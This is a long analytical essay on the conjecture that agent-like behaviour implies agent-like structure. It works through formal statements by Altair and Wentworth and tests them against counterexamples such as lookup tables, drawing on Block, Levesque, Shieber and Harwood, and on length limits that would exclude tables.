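# Counterexamples to the claim that agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure

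## Stating the conjecture so that it can be tested

The agent-like structure conjecture, which some authors call the agent structure problem, is that agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure. A system shows agent-like behavior when it reliably steers its environment toward a specific outcome from many starting conditions. It has agent-like structure when it contains a world model (internal information that predicts how the environment responds to actions), a process that uses the model to search or plan, and a representation of the goal. The conjecture comes from agent foundations, a field that tries to define agents mathematically. *Agent structure problem*, from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, makes the more cautious claim that a system that behaves like an agent *probably* has the structure of one.

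Interest in the conjecture comes from AI safety. Developers train a machine-learning system until its error on some measure is low enough, and they know that error far better than they know what the system computes. Dovetail reasons that if the conjecture is mostly true, outward performance alone bounds how agentic a system is. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail considers these less dangerous. This also assumes that the danger lies in the structure. A system that takes the same actions as a harmful planner in the same situations does the same harm, whatever its structure, so it can be safer only in situations where the two would act differently.

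Dovetail's *Agent* argues informally for the conjecture. A sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment can make them worse in another. A system that improves matters in every environment must therefore use its observations to work out which one it is in, and act accordingly. So it must have some kind of model. Most of this is hard to dispute, provided that no single sequence of actions works everywhere. The inference to a model is weaker, because a system can react differently to different observations without holding anything that predicts consequences. The argument also does not show that the system plans. Most of the counterexamples rely on these gaps.

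### From a question to a prize problem

Scott Garrabrant asked "Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?" on 23 August 2019, in the earliest post that LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* lists on the subject (LessWrong is the forum where most of this discussion took place). He conceded at once that the question was badly specified. What he wanted to know was whether anyone could define its fuzzy terms so that the implication came out true, useful and faithful to the original idea. He mostly expected the answer to be no, though he thought the attempt would help people see what the terms ought to mean. He also pointed out a cheap way to succeed: define agent-like behavior as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. The theorem is then true and empty. (A longer version of his question also allows the architecture to sit in the system's causal history, which matters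 chiefly for lookup tables.)

In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered a $5,000 prize for a precise statement and proof of a selection theorem, which is a theorem for inferring something about a system's internal structure from the performance it was selected for. His premise was that a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. His conclusion was that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches one as the size of the model or the strength of the optimization grows.

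In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022), John Wentworth, whose research program Kwa was summarizing, then set out which solutions he would accept. He defined a search process as something that takes in a goal or problem, from a fairly broad range of them, and returns a plan that solves it. It need not enumerate actions one by one. It counts as part of the system's structure because it is isolated, exchanging only the goal, the plan and random noise with the rest of the system. The world model is a similarly isolated component that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Wentworth did not specify what form those queries take.

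Wentworth added "robustly" to Kwa's premise after a reader objected, in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, that a system shielded from most outside influences could hold its target with simple heuristics. The reader said the premise should describe something more like a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature while a hostile civilization tries to cool it, and proposed putting "robustly" before "steers". Wentworth agreed, replying that he had intended robustness all along and was so used to assuming it that he had not noticed the word was missing. The premise now depends largely on "robustly", but nobody has said how many disturbances the system must withstand or how hostile they may be.

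### Altair's framework

The fullest attempt to supply such quantities is *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, April 2024), which describes three months of work by a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program. The team did not find a theorem. Altair declined to call the idea a conjecture because a conjecture needs a definite truth value, and he had specified only the types of several objects in it, meaning the kinds of inputs they take and outputs they return.

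His setting has two halves that take turns. One half is the *policy*, a neutral word for any system that receives observations and returns actions, whatever is inside it. The other half is the environment. Write m for the internal state of the policy and s for the state of the environment. At each step:

- the environment emits an observation, o = obs(s);
- the policy updates its internal state to m′ = Φ_π(m, o) and returns an action, a = act(m′);
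- the environment moves to a new state, s′ = Φ_env(s, a).

For simplicity, Altair lets observations and actions be single bits. Take a heating controller as an example. The environment state covers the room's temperature, the weather and the position of the windows. The observation bit records whether the room is below 20 degrees, and the action bit sets the heater on or off.

We would learn little from testing a policy in a single room, so the framework measures its performance across an *environment class*, ENV, which is a set of possible environments. For the controller, ENV might hold a thousand rooms with different insulation and weather. The environments share one set of possible states, which makes results comparable between them, but each has its own dynamics and way of turning states into observations. The policies also form a class, POL. Running a policy π from POL in every member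 of ENV for T steps produces a collection of trajectories, which perf(π, T) summarizes as one number. For the controller, this number could be the share of the first T minutes in which the room stays within a degree of 20, averaged over the rooms.

Two more functions complete the list. The *description length* len(π) is the number of bits needed to write the policy down in a fixed language. The degree of structure, struct(π), runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for an ideal agent that has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. Altair can then filter the policy class:

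POL(T, r, n) = { π : perf(π, T) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }

These are the policies that score at least r over T steps and take no more than n bits to write down. The hope is that longer runs, higher scores and tighter length limits leave a set in which agent-like structure is common, and eventually unavoidable. The aim is to find a function ε such that struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε for every policy in the filtered set. Setting ε to 1 everywhere satisfies this but gives no information, so a useful result must show how fast ε falls, and whether it falls at all when several quantities change together.

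Both thresholds can be tightened only so far. With one-bit actions, there are only 2^T possible action sequences in T steps, so there are finitely many possible scores, and raising r far enough leaves no policies in the set. Altair therefore measures the shortfall from ideal performance instead of the raw score. The length limit n cannot be lower than the length of an actual agent, or it would exclude the policies the theorem is about. A length limit can therefore remove policies longer than an agent, but not shorter ones.

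### A naive statement and its open slots

With these terms in place one can write down a version of the conjecture plain enough to fail:

**Naive statement.** Every policy that performs well in every environment of the class has agent-like structure.

This statement of the conjecture puts no limit on length, and "performs well" means scoring at least r over T steps in each environment separately. It leaves four parts unspecified, and a better statement must specify all of them.

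1. **Which policies?** POL has to contain programs or mechanisms, not just functions from observations to actions, because two programs can compute the same function in quite different ways and structure is a property of the program. Altair wants the class broad enough to include lookup tables, utility maximizers and the algorithms inside real machine-learning models that nobody yet understands. A narrower class makes a theorem easier to prove and less likely to cover the systems people care about.

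2. **Which environments?** The class may be finite or infinite, deterministic or random. Wentworth sets a minimum: the framework must be able to represent the everyday world, which rules out environments with no hidden state and those with too few states. This is a demanding condition. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026), for instance, assumes a controlled Markov process whose full state the policy observes, so its theorem would not qualify for the prize however sound the proof.

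3. **Which performance measure?** The naive statement looks at the worst environment. Expected utility, which Altair calls the most natural choice, looks at the average, and so requires a probability for each environment as well as a value for each state. The difference is easy to see with the heating controller. An average score of 0.99 over a thousand equally likely rooms is compatible with perfect control in 990 of them and complete failure in the other ten. How hard the task is matters too. If a few lucky opening moves secure the maximum score, a high score is evidence of very little.

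4. **Which conclusion?** The naive statement asks for the world model, the planner and the goal together. Altair lists weaker and stronger alternatives, among them that policies with above-average scores have *some* positive amount of agent-like structure, that the only optimal policy is exactly the agent-structured one, or that good policies end up containing a model of the particular environment they are in. He also allows that agent structure might turn out to be formally undecidable.

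Published theorems so far prove only part of the naive conclusion. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extract a predictive model of the environment from the policy of any agent that generalizes to multi-step goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives world models and belief-like memory from low average regret (the shortfall from the best achievable performance). *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* measures how much information about the world an optimal policy contains, and explicitly makes no claim about the form of a world model. By Wentworth's standard for world models, a theorem does not count if it shows only that a system behaves *as if* it had one.

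### What a counterexample must show

The naive statement begins with "every", so one policy refutes it if that policy belongs to the class, reaches the required score in each environment, and lacks at least one of the world model, the planner and the represented goal. Recording which of these it lacks is useful, because a policy with a world model but no planner refutes the naive statement without refuting the claim that good policies contain world models.

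The absence of agent-like structure is the hardest of these to establish, because definitions of structure differ. Wentworth requires components with a clean interface between them. Dovetail's *Agent* allows the world model to be mixed up with the planning strategy and treats structure as a matter of degree. Alex Flint's sketch of a planner that never stores a separate world model fails Wentworth's definition but could meet Dovetail's. A counterexample is more convincing if it lacks structure under both definitions.

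A single policy without the structure also cannot refute Kwa's conclusion, because "very likely" allows rare exceptions. Refuting it requires showing that such policies make up a substantial share of the filtered set. That share is undefined without a way to weight the policies, and Kwa's wording does not specify one.

Wentworth sets a still higher bar. Flint asked him whether a single system that steers far-away parts of the world, with no world model and no planning, would be a sufficient disproof. Wentworth answered that it could be in principle, but that he would not be surprised to conclude that his problem description had left something out. He wants a disproof to argue that nothing basically like the claim is true. A proof can use any one framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all of them. He expects many people to model systems as arbitrary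 programs and then invoke Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide a non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. This would not persuade him, because neither real agents nor real environments are arbitrary programs. Real environments have a lot of helpful regularity, such as a finite speed at which information travels and physical laws that are the same everywhere, and a disproof has to hold even given that regularity. His example of a successful disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gödel proved for one formal system of arithmetic by an argument that carries over to any other that is expressive enough.

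Flint then offered some examples that he called naive. A nuclear bomb reliably drives many distant objects into a disordered, high-entropy state, though Flint granted that such states may not be a small share of those the objects could be in. A pathogen steers a whole population toward coughing. A computer with an automated exploit takes over machines across the internet. Adam Jermyn, another commenter, replied with conditions that these examples fail to meet. The bomb does the same thing wherever it goes off, so perhaps the actions should have to depend on the starting situation. The exploit and the pathogen aren't robust, because the exploit works only until someone patches it and the pathogen only until immune systems or vaccines catch up.

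These replies are reasonable, but they show how adding conditions could make a conjecture impossible to refute. Wentworth considers it fair to add conditions, and admits that whether one is too restrictive is subjective. Adding conditions has gone too far when it produces Garrabrant's empty theorem. A condition repairs the conjecture only if one can check it without first looking for the structure that the theorem is supposed to prove. "The policy is at most n bits long" and "the policy reaches score r in each of these environments" pass this test, but "the policy succeeds for the right reasons" fails it.

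Kwa would pay for a disproof only if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement. Altair is more open to a disproof. He writes that a proof that some policy with no agent structure at all can still perform robustly well would excite him as much as a proof of the conjecture, because either result would clarify what agents are. Each counterexample to the naive statement therefore shows not only that the statement is false, but also which slot needs a condition and how strong that condition has to be.

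The first counterexample is the lookup table, which can copy any policy's behavior over a finite run and so threatens every version of the conjecture that doesn't limit size. The second is short reactive rules, which no length limit can exclude. The third is narrow goals and environments, where a policy can score well because the task is easy. This case leads to the theorems that require competence at many goals. The last counterexamples are policies trained to imitate planners. They may be both compact and broadly competent, and we can tell whether a size limit would exclude them only by estimating how large a policy must be if it does no planning.

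## Testing the statement against a lookup table

A lookup table stores one action for each observation history and does no computation beyond looking it up. For any deterministic policy and any number of steps T, some lookup table returns the same actions for T steps in every environment. If the policy performs well over those steps, so does the table, even though it has no world model, planner or represented goal, so the naive statement is false.

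### Copying a policy into a table

To build the table, feed the policy every possible sequence of one observation, then every sequence of two, and so on up to length T. For each sequence o₁, …, o_k, start again from the policy's initial internal state m₀ and apply Altair's update function Φ_π once for each observation:

m_k = Φ_π(… Φ_π(Φ_π(m₀, o₁), o₂) …, o_k)

Then write the resulting action, act(m_k), in the row for that sequence. The row doesn't need to record the policy's earlier actions, because the observations already determine them. (For a policy that flips coins, each row would hold a probability for each action.)

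If the policy and the table run in separate copies of the same deterministic environment, both receive the same first observation and return the same first action. Both copies then move to the same state and emit the same second observation. The histories still match, so the second actions match too, and this continues for T steps. In a random environment, individual runs can differ, but each possible run has the same probability under the table as under the policy.

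The size of a lookup table grows rapidly with the number of steps. With ten possible observations there are 10^k histories of length k, so a table for 20 steps has 10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ rows, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰. With four possible actions, each row takes two bits if the rows are in a fixed order, because the history then gives the row's address. The total is 2.2 × 10²⁰ bits, or roughly 28 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). A table for five steps takes 28 kilobytes and one for ten steps takes 2.8 gigabytes. Each further step multiplies the size by ten, while going from four actions to sixteen only doubles it.

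When the table runs, it records the observations so far and looks up the matching row. It never predicts an action's outcome or compares actions, and nothing in it marks an outcome as wanted. Someone who studied the rows could still learn a good deal about the environment. Richens and colleagues recover their model from a policy's choices alone, so they would recover the same model from a table that made the same choices. But the table doesn't use that information. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests that a lookup table might have an agent-structure score of exactly zero.

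No behavioral test of T steps or fewer can distinguish the table from the policy. A tester sends observations and records actions, and may choose each observation based on the earlier actions. The table has a row for every sequence the tester could choose, so it produces the same transcript as the policy, and any verdict based only on the transcript is the same for both. The tester could learn something from the size of the device or how long it takes to respond, but these are not behavior under the naive statement.

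Every finite test has a lookup table that passes it, but it doesn't follow that one finite table passes every finite test. A table built for a test of T steps has no row for step T + 1, so it returns its default action, the one it gives for every unlisted input. If that action is wrong, a tester who draws the test's length at random, with no upper limit, has some chance of catching the table.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes to filter out tables by requiring robustness. For any finite table, there may be a larger environment class in which it performs badly because it lacks rows for what happens there. This requirement filters out a table that lists only the histories its original environments produce, but not the complete table, which has a row for every history of up to T observations and so matches the original policy in any environment that uses the same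 ten observations. Only a longer run or an unfamiliar kind of observation can distinguish the complete table from the original policy.

### Tables in the philosophy of mind

Philosophers were arguing about lookup tables long before anyone proposed the agent-like structure conjecture. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that no capacity to give sensible replies is enough for intelligence by describing a machine that has such a capacity but, he thought, is obviously not intelligent.

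Suppose the test lasts an hour, so that only finitely many typed conversations are possible. A large team of programmers lists all of those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. Block also describes a version that stores a tree, with one reply for each thing the judge could say at each point, which makes it a lookup table in the sense used here. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and attributes everything clever in its replies to the programmers.

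*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his explanation, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The agent-like structure conjecture doesn't depend on who is right, because one can look for a world model or a planner inside a system whatever intelligence turns out to be.

Block raised the problem of size himself. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller, because only the judge's remarks branch. If the judge contributes fifty of the hundred sentences, Block's figures give about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, still far too many. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his opponents were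 making a claim about what the concept of intelligence means. He added that it might even be physically possible, if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and the tapes can be as small as one likes.

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, argued that thought experiments need closer scrutiny. His target was John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Levesque changed the task to addition, which is easy to analyze. A person who cannot add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and looks up each sum in Book A. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number picks the chapter, the second picks the section, and the twentieth leads to the sum, which the person copies out.

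Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person is not adding. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. (The usual estimate for the observable universe is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each would have to hold even more.) The order of the numbers does not affect their sum, so the book could list each collection of twenty numbers just once, but this would shrink it by a factor of at most about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ and leave more than 10¹⁸¹ entries. A book with only 10²⁰ of the answers would almost never help, since it would contain a random list with probability 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

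Levesque's Book B does the same job in a few pages. It contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying digits. Levesque argues that a person who memorizes Book B really does learn to add, even if they never find out that the procedures are for addition.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test a memorizing machine could pass. He assumed that conversation carries about 16.7 bits per second, from 200 words a minute at five bits a word. A test of t seconds then has about 2^(16.7t) possible courses, and the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each. Shieber allowed it one bit per Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ meters across, which he called a gross overestimate of what matter can hold. Even with a store 6.9 billion light-years in radius, the machine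 runs out of conversation after 36.6 seconds. Making the radius ten times larger adds only 0.6 seconds. (Shieber's calculation contains a slip in converting Planck lengths to meters, but correcting it shortens the limit by only about a quarter of a second.)

A store that size is also too wide to be useful, because signals from its far side would arrive long after the test had ended. Once Shieber accounted for travel time, the limit fell to about 27 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimeter, it is 5.6 seconds. His summary in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds". The 28-exabyte table is on a similar scale, since twenty observations with ten possible values each together carry about 66 bits, as much as four seconds of talk at Shieber's rate.

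### Possible in principle and able to exist

Block asks whether the table is possible in principle, while Shieber asks whether it could exist under the laws of physics. In an earlier short article, Shieber accepted that passing the test does not logically imply intelligence.

A counterexample to a theorem only has to be possible in principle. If the policy class POL contains every program, it contains the lookup table, even if the table is too large to physically exist, and that one exception is enough to refute the claim. A claim about the systems that people actually build is different, because a table that could not exist doesn't contradict it. Someone defending the conjecture can therefore appeal to physical limits only if the statement includes them as a condition, most simply a maximum size.

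Whether the table is physically possible or possible only in principle depends on how many steps it must cover. Levesque put the limit of what engineers could build in 2009 at 10²⁰ stored numbers, so the twenty-step table would be an enormous project but is physically possible. With the same ten observations and 200 steps, the table has 1.1 × 10²⁰⁰ rows, about as many as Book A has entries, and is possible only in principle.

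Block discussed a condition of this kind after Daniel Dennett suggested to him that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts an exponential explosion of search. Block objected that this restricts internal processing, so the definition is no longer purely behavioral. This objection doesn't affect the conjecture, which was never purely behavioral and can limit length in its premise. But his other objection, that "averts" is ambiguous, does apply. The word can mean that a system postpones the explosion for long enough, which some memorizing machine might manage, or that it avoids the explosion altogether, which even human brains may not do. Someone writing a theorem faces the same choice. They can set a maximum table size at a fixed T, or they can require that size not grow exponentially with T, which makes the theorem a claim about a family of policies, one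 for each horizon.

Excluding tables also doesn't show that the remaining policies have any particular structure. Levesque does infer structure in the case of addition. He argues that when memory is too small to look up the answer, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, manipulate the pieces and put the answer together. If the procedure works for any list of numbers, or someone can easily adapt it to do so, he argues that we would call it addition. He points out that a fast multiplication method discovered in 1962 looks nothing like the one children learn, and that everyone still calls it multiplication.

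This argument is persuasive about arithmetic, partly because Levesque defines addition so broadly that almost any general procedure counts if it gets the sums right by working on the numbers. An equally broad definition of planning would count every compact, successful policy as a planner, which leads back to Garrabrant's empty theorem. To avoid this, a theorem needs a definition of planning that is fixed before we look at which policies are left.

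Another of Levesque's books, Book C, comes with a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the person uses it repeatedly to work through the list. Levesque counts this as addition too, in base ten billion. A policy can therefore contain an enormous table and still have the structure in question, if the procedure around the table supplies it. For Levesque, a person who looks up the sum of two numbers in a single step is not adding, because that step provides no method for handling longer lists.

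### Moving the structure into the history

Garrabrant did not regard the lookup table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to produce a table that behaves like an agent might be to use agent-like architecture to search for one. The longer version of his conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

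Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, had already argued this way about consciousness. (The title abbreviates "Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle" and "Giant Lookup Table". A zombie here is something that behaves like a conscious person but isn't conscious.) He imagines a giant lookup table controlling a human body that writes philosophy papers about its inner life. Almost every possible table of that size would produce gibberish, so it is very improbable that anyone would have this one. Yudkowsky's rule is to trace the improbability to its source, where he expects to find something conscious.

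The easy case is a table that a planner filled in, as in the construction above. The planner ran once for every history, and the table replays its choices. The program has no agent-like structure, but its causal history does, so the wider conjecture holds. Yudkowsky compares such a table to a cellphone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person on the line. Block considered a similar comparison with a two-way radio, but noted that the person behind a radio hears the questions, whereas the people who wrote the table finished their work before the judge typed anything. They are not there to respond if something happens that they did not provide for.

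*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues for excluding from the discussion any table that sentient beings created by acting out responses to all possible inputs. Block's programmers, who imagine what Aunt Bertha would say, seem to break this ground rule. The rule stops the table's defenders from relying on a mind to produce the responses, but it also makes it harder to explain where the sensible responses came from.

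A program of a few lines could print every possible table, given unlimited time. With 1.1 × 10²⁰ rows and four actions, the number of different tables has about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ digits, and some of those tables would perform superbly. But the program is not itself a policy. To get one, somebody has to choose a table from the output, and specifying which one takes about 2.2 × 10²⁰ bits, as many as the table contains. The chosen table's good performance therefore comes entirely from the choice. Garrabrant's clause about attention covers this case, since the process that points to a good table may need agent-like architecture to find it.

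Whether the wider conjecture holds depends on how the lookup table is chosen. One method is to simulate every table in every environment, score the results and keep the best. This method has a model, a goal and a crude search, so the conjecture plausibly holds. Another method is to try the tables in the real environments and keep whichever does best. This method has a score to maximize, but it doesn't predict what any table will do.

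A humanlike table could also arise by chance. Yudkowsky imagines an opponent who insists that someone draws one by pure luck from a bin of all possible tables. Yudkowsky answers that the improbability now comes from the philosopher who specified the scenario, and the philosopher is conscious. He grants that if it really happened by luck, the table would not be conscious. Block similarly says that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. A table produced by luck thus has no agent-like structure inside it or in its history, which leaves only the clause about attention.

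That clause makes the conjecture too easy to defend. Read literally, it is true of every counterexample anyone could put forward, because some person must have noticed the example and people are agents. This holds even if that person had no influence on how well the example performs. The clause is informative only if it requires the process to have *selected* the program for its behavior. Under that reading, a lucky table that somebody merely stumbles on is a real counterexample.

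A lookup table that behaves like an agent by luck is at least a very improbable counterexample. If bits fall at random, a particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^−n, so a planner that fits into a billion bits is far more likely to appear than a particular table of 2.2 × 10²⁰ bits that copies it. The odds of drawing *some* good table are better, because rows for histories that never occur can hold anything, but they are still minute in a demanding environment class. Garrabrant hoped that a probabilistic version of his claim might work, and against lucky tables it probably does. This holds even in a universe large enough to contain every table, because the good ones would still be a tiny share of the total.

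The argument from improbability works only against long programs. In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, one reader used it against Flint's example of a computer with an automated exploit. The reader argued that very few initial states of a computer contain such an exploit, so the system has to include the programmer, who does have a world model. The reply was that very few arrangements of atoms contain a programmer either. An exploit is much simpler than a human, so it is more likely to form by chance. This reply fails for the giant table, which is longer than the planner it copies, but it applies to any short program that performs well.

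### Histories without a clear planner

Flint's other examples in those comments are harder to deal with because their histories contain a great deal of optimization but no obvious planner. In one, an animal species spreads from where it began and changes the environments it colonizes. Flint suggests treating all the generations that went through natural selection as the system, and the individual animals as something like messages it sends out. On this view, the system reshapes distant places slowly but fairly robustly.

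Jermyn, who had answers to Flint's earlier examples, found this one the most confusing. He could see a sort of world model in DNA, which has adapted to the world, and a sort of very short-sighted planning in the animals' mating choices. But he thought this description needed so many caveats that "world model" and "planning" might be the wrong concepts.

Flint then offered an artificial version in which a computer sends out simple robots that go to a place, collect a resource and build something. Flint stipulates that no robot plans or has a world model. Each day the computer identifies the robots that did best the day before and deploys more like them. If there is a world model or a planning process anywhere, Flint says, it is distributed across the computer, the robots and the world.

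Flint next makes the factory faster. The robots send back video, which the computer uses to train a predictor that estimates the outcome of a robot's policy. The computer then searches for policies with good predicted outcomes. In this version, the predictor is clearly the world model and the search is the planning process. He got these distinct parts only by speeding up a process in which neither was clear. He suspects that an explicit model with explicit search is one tidy design that human engineers have settled on, and that not every natural process has to use it.

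Suppose each factory stores its robots' policies as lookup tables. The wider conjecture holds for the factory with the predictor. Whether it holds for the factory that only selects depends on whether varying, testing and keeping the best counts as agent-like architecture. If it does, natural selection is agent-like, as is the history of every bacterium, and the conjecture has very little content. If it doesn't, the factory is a counterexample to the wider conjecture, as long as selection alone can produce tables that perform well.

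There is reason to doubt that trial and error alone can fill a large table. Each twenty-step run covers only one of the 10²⁰ histories of length 20. If all of them can occur, trial and error needs at least 10²⁰ runs to reach every row once, which would take about three million years at a million runs per second. A process that fills the table sooner must apply what it learned in some rows to others, so it must have found some regularity in the environment. This doesn't show that the process plans, but it suggests that the wider conjecture would be more promising if a limit on the number of trials replaced its vague condition about "causal history".

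### What the wider claim says about the system at hand

Under the wider conjecture, someone who found a lookup table that reliably steered its surroundings could conclude that something more capable had probably produced it. Garrabrant compared the kind of result he wanted to the claim that correlation does imply causation. A correlation between two things does not show that either causes the other, but it is evidence of a causal connection somewhere, perhaps through a common cause. One reply to his question proposed looking at proofs instead of histories, so that every *short* proof that a program behaves like an agent should point to some agent-like architecture. The planner's table fits this proposal well, because one can argue that the table performs well from how the planner chose its rows, and would otherwise have to check the rows themselves.

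Safety researchers want to infer what a trained system contains from how well it performs, but the wider conjecture no longer supports that inference. Every trained system has human engineers in its causal history, so the conjecture's conclusion is true of all of them however well they perform, just as it is true of a thermostat or a printed bus timetable. Restricting the history to the training process avoids this problem but brings back the question of whether selection counts as agent-like. Even when training plainly involved a planner, as with a policy that learned to imitate one, the policy itself may not plan.

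Suppose a device has steered its environment well for twenty steps and an obstacle appears at step 21. If the device contains a planner, it may find a way around. If it is a twenty-step table, it returns its default action, whatever the obstacle is. The wider conjecture is true in both cases, so it does not help predict which will happen or show how to control the device. Changing what the table does requires rewriting its rows. Changing the goal of the planner that wrote them, or switching that planner off, has no effect.

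A theorem about the system at hand must therefore show that the structure is in the program itself, and it needs a condition that excludes the lookup table. The obvious choice is a condition based on length, because each extra step multiplies the number of rows in the table by ten, while the planner that filled them in can stay the same length.

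## Choosing a size bound that excludes lookup tables

The conjecture can exclude lookup tables either by limiting the policy's description length or by having the environment keep growing until any finite table has too few rows to cover it.

To set a length limit, we need to know how short a table can be. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, imagines a black box that takes in strings of bits, returns other strings, and appears to compute some function f. The box may contain a program that works out f(x) for every possible x, or just a table. Testing alone can't settle which, but a tester who also knows the length of the program in the box can sometimes rule out the table. A program for f(x) = x + 1 stays the same length however many strings it is tested on, while a table needs another entry for each new input it gets right.

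### The smallest possible table

Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input-output pair and answers by searching the list. For a hundred inputs of a billion bits each, writing out the inputs and outputs in full takes at least 200 billion bits. A shorter table stores a brief codeword in place of each string and adds a program that translates between the two. Harwood still calls this a table because each input has an identifiable row.

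The codewords sit end to end, so the program has to be able to tell where one stops and the next starts. With the codewords 0, 1 and 01, the string 01 could be one entry or two. A code that never leaves this kind of doubt is *uniquely decodable*, and the Kraft-McMillan inequality limits how short its codewords can be. If their lengths are l₁, …, l_N, then

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … + 2^(−l_N) ≤ 1

The inequality limits the codewords' total to 1, where a one-bit codeword counts as 1/2, a two-bit codeword as 1/4, and a three-bit codeword as 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 add up to exactly 1, so shortening one of them means lengthening another.

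Suppose the table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and codeword i appears n_i times. The table's length is then

L = n₁l₁ + n₂l₂ + … + n_N l_N

The shortest table spends the whole budget, since any budget left over could go toward a shorter codeword. It also gives the shortest codewords to the commonest entries. Harwood finds the exact lengths with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimizing one quantity while holding another fixed. The method gives one equation for each codeword, all with the same unknown constant λ:

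n_i = λ ln(2) · 2^(−l_i)

Now add these equations together. The left sides sum to m. On the right, the powers of two sum to 1, which leaves λ ln(2). So λ ln(2) = m, and putting this back into each equation gives

l_i = log₂(m / n_i)

An entry that fills a quarter of the table gets a two-bit codeword, and one that appears only once gets log₂(m) bits. The minimum length is therefore

L_min = Σ n_i log₂(m / n_i) = m × H

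where H is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits it takes to identify one picked at random. The smallest table is as long as the number of entries times their entropy.

This formula leaves out the programs that translate codewords and search the list, so a real table is longer, sometimes enormously. For the hundred inputs of a billion bits each, it gives only about 1,500 bits, because the contents of the strings are in the translating program. Underestimating is safe for ruling out tables, because a program that is shorter than L_min and passes every test isn't a table of this kind. Such a program might still compute some other function that agrees with f on the inputs tested, and Harwood describes the result as a very weak selection theorem.

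His example is a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs are different, L_min is m log₂(m), which reaches a million bits when m is about 63,000. Correct answers on about 31,500 inputs therefore rule out a lookup table.

### A policy with four actions

For a policy, the inputs are observation histories, called situations from here on, and the outputs are actions. Suppose the policy is a program of 10⁶ bits with four actions, and each action is the right one in a quarter of K distinct situations. A table for these has 2K entries. Each history appears once and gets a codeword of log₂(2K) bits. Each action appears K/4 times and gets log₂(8) = 3 bits. The total is

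K log₂(2K) + 3K = K (log₂ K + 4)

This passes a million bits when K is about 51,000, so a million-bit program that acts correctly in 51,000 distinct situations can't be a table that stores its inputs in this way. With ten possible observations, there are 111,110 histories of up to five steps, so five steps can supply enough situations.

The threshold depends on details of the table. Harwood uses three bits to choose among four actions, one more than necessary, because a single code covers both columns and each codeword also has to show whether it stands for a history or an action. A program written to expect histories and actions in alternation can use a separate code for each column, which raises the threshold to about 56,000 situations. Harwood also assumed that a table gives a wrong answer or an error message for any input it doesn't list. A table with a default action can omit the rows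 where the default is right, a quarter of the total, which raises the threshold to about 69,000 even with a single code.

A table saves far more space if it doesn't store the histories. When the rows are in a fixed order, the history determines the row's address and the row holds only a two-bit action, as in the 28-exabyte table of the previous section. A million bits hold 500,000 such rows. Under a literal reading of Harwood's definition, this may not be a lookup table, since it stores no representation of its inputs. But it has no more of a world model or a planner than a table that stores them. Anyone who wants to exclude tables from the conjecture should therefore require about 500,000 situations rather than 51,000.

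Even that number is correct only if the four actions are equally common. If one action is right 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, the entropy falls from 2 bits per action to about 0.24, and testers need more than four million situations to rule out the table. Harwood therefore advises testers to choose inputs that should lead to many different outputs. If several actions would do equally well in a situation, the table can also store whichever takes the fewest bits.

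A table that only has to perform well in a given environment class needs rows only for the histories that occur there. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* argues that a table needs a row for every observation sequence and so grows exponentially with time, but this is true only of a complete table. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces a single run, and therefore one history per step. A thousand such environments, tested for 100 steps each, produce at most 100,000 histories. A table can store the actions for all of them in 200,000 bits, and doubling the number of steps only doubles its length. The table has to grow exponentially only if many different observations can follow the same history, either because the environments are random or because there are very many of them.

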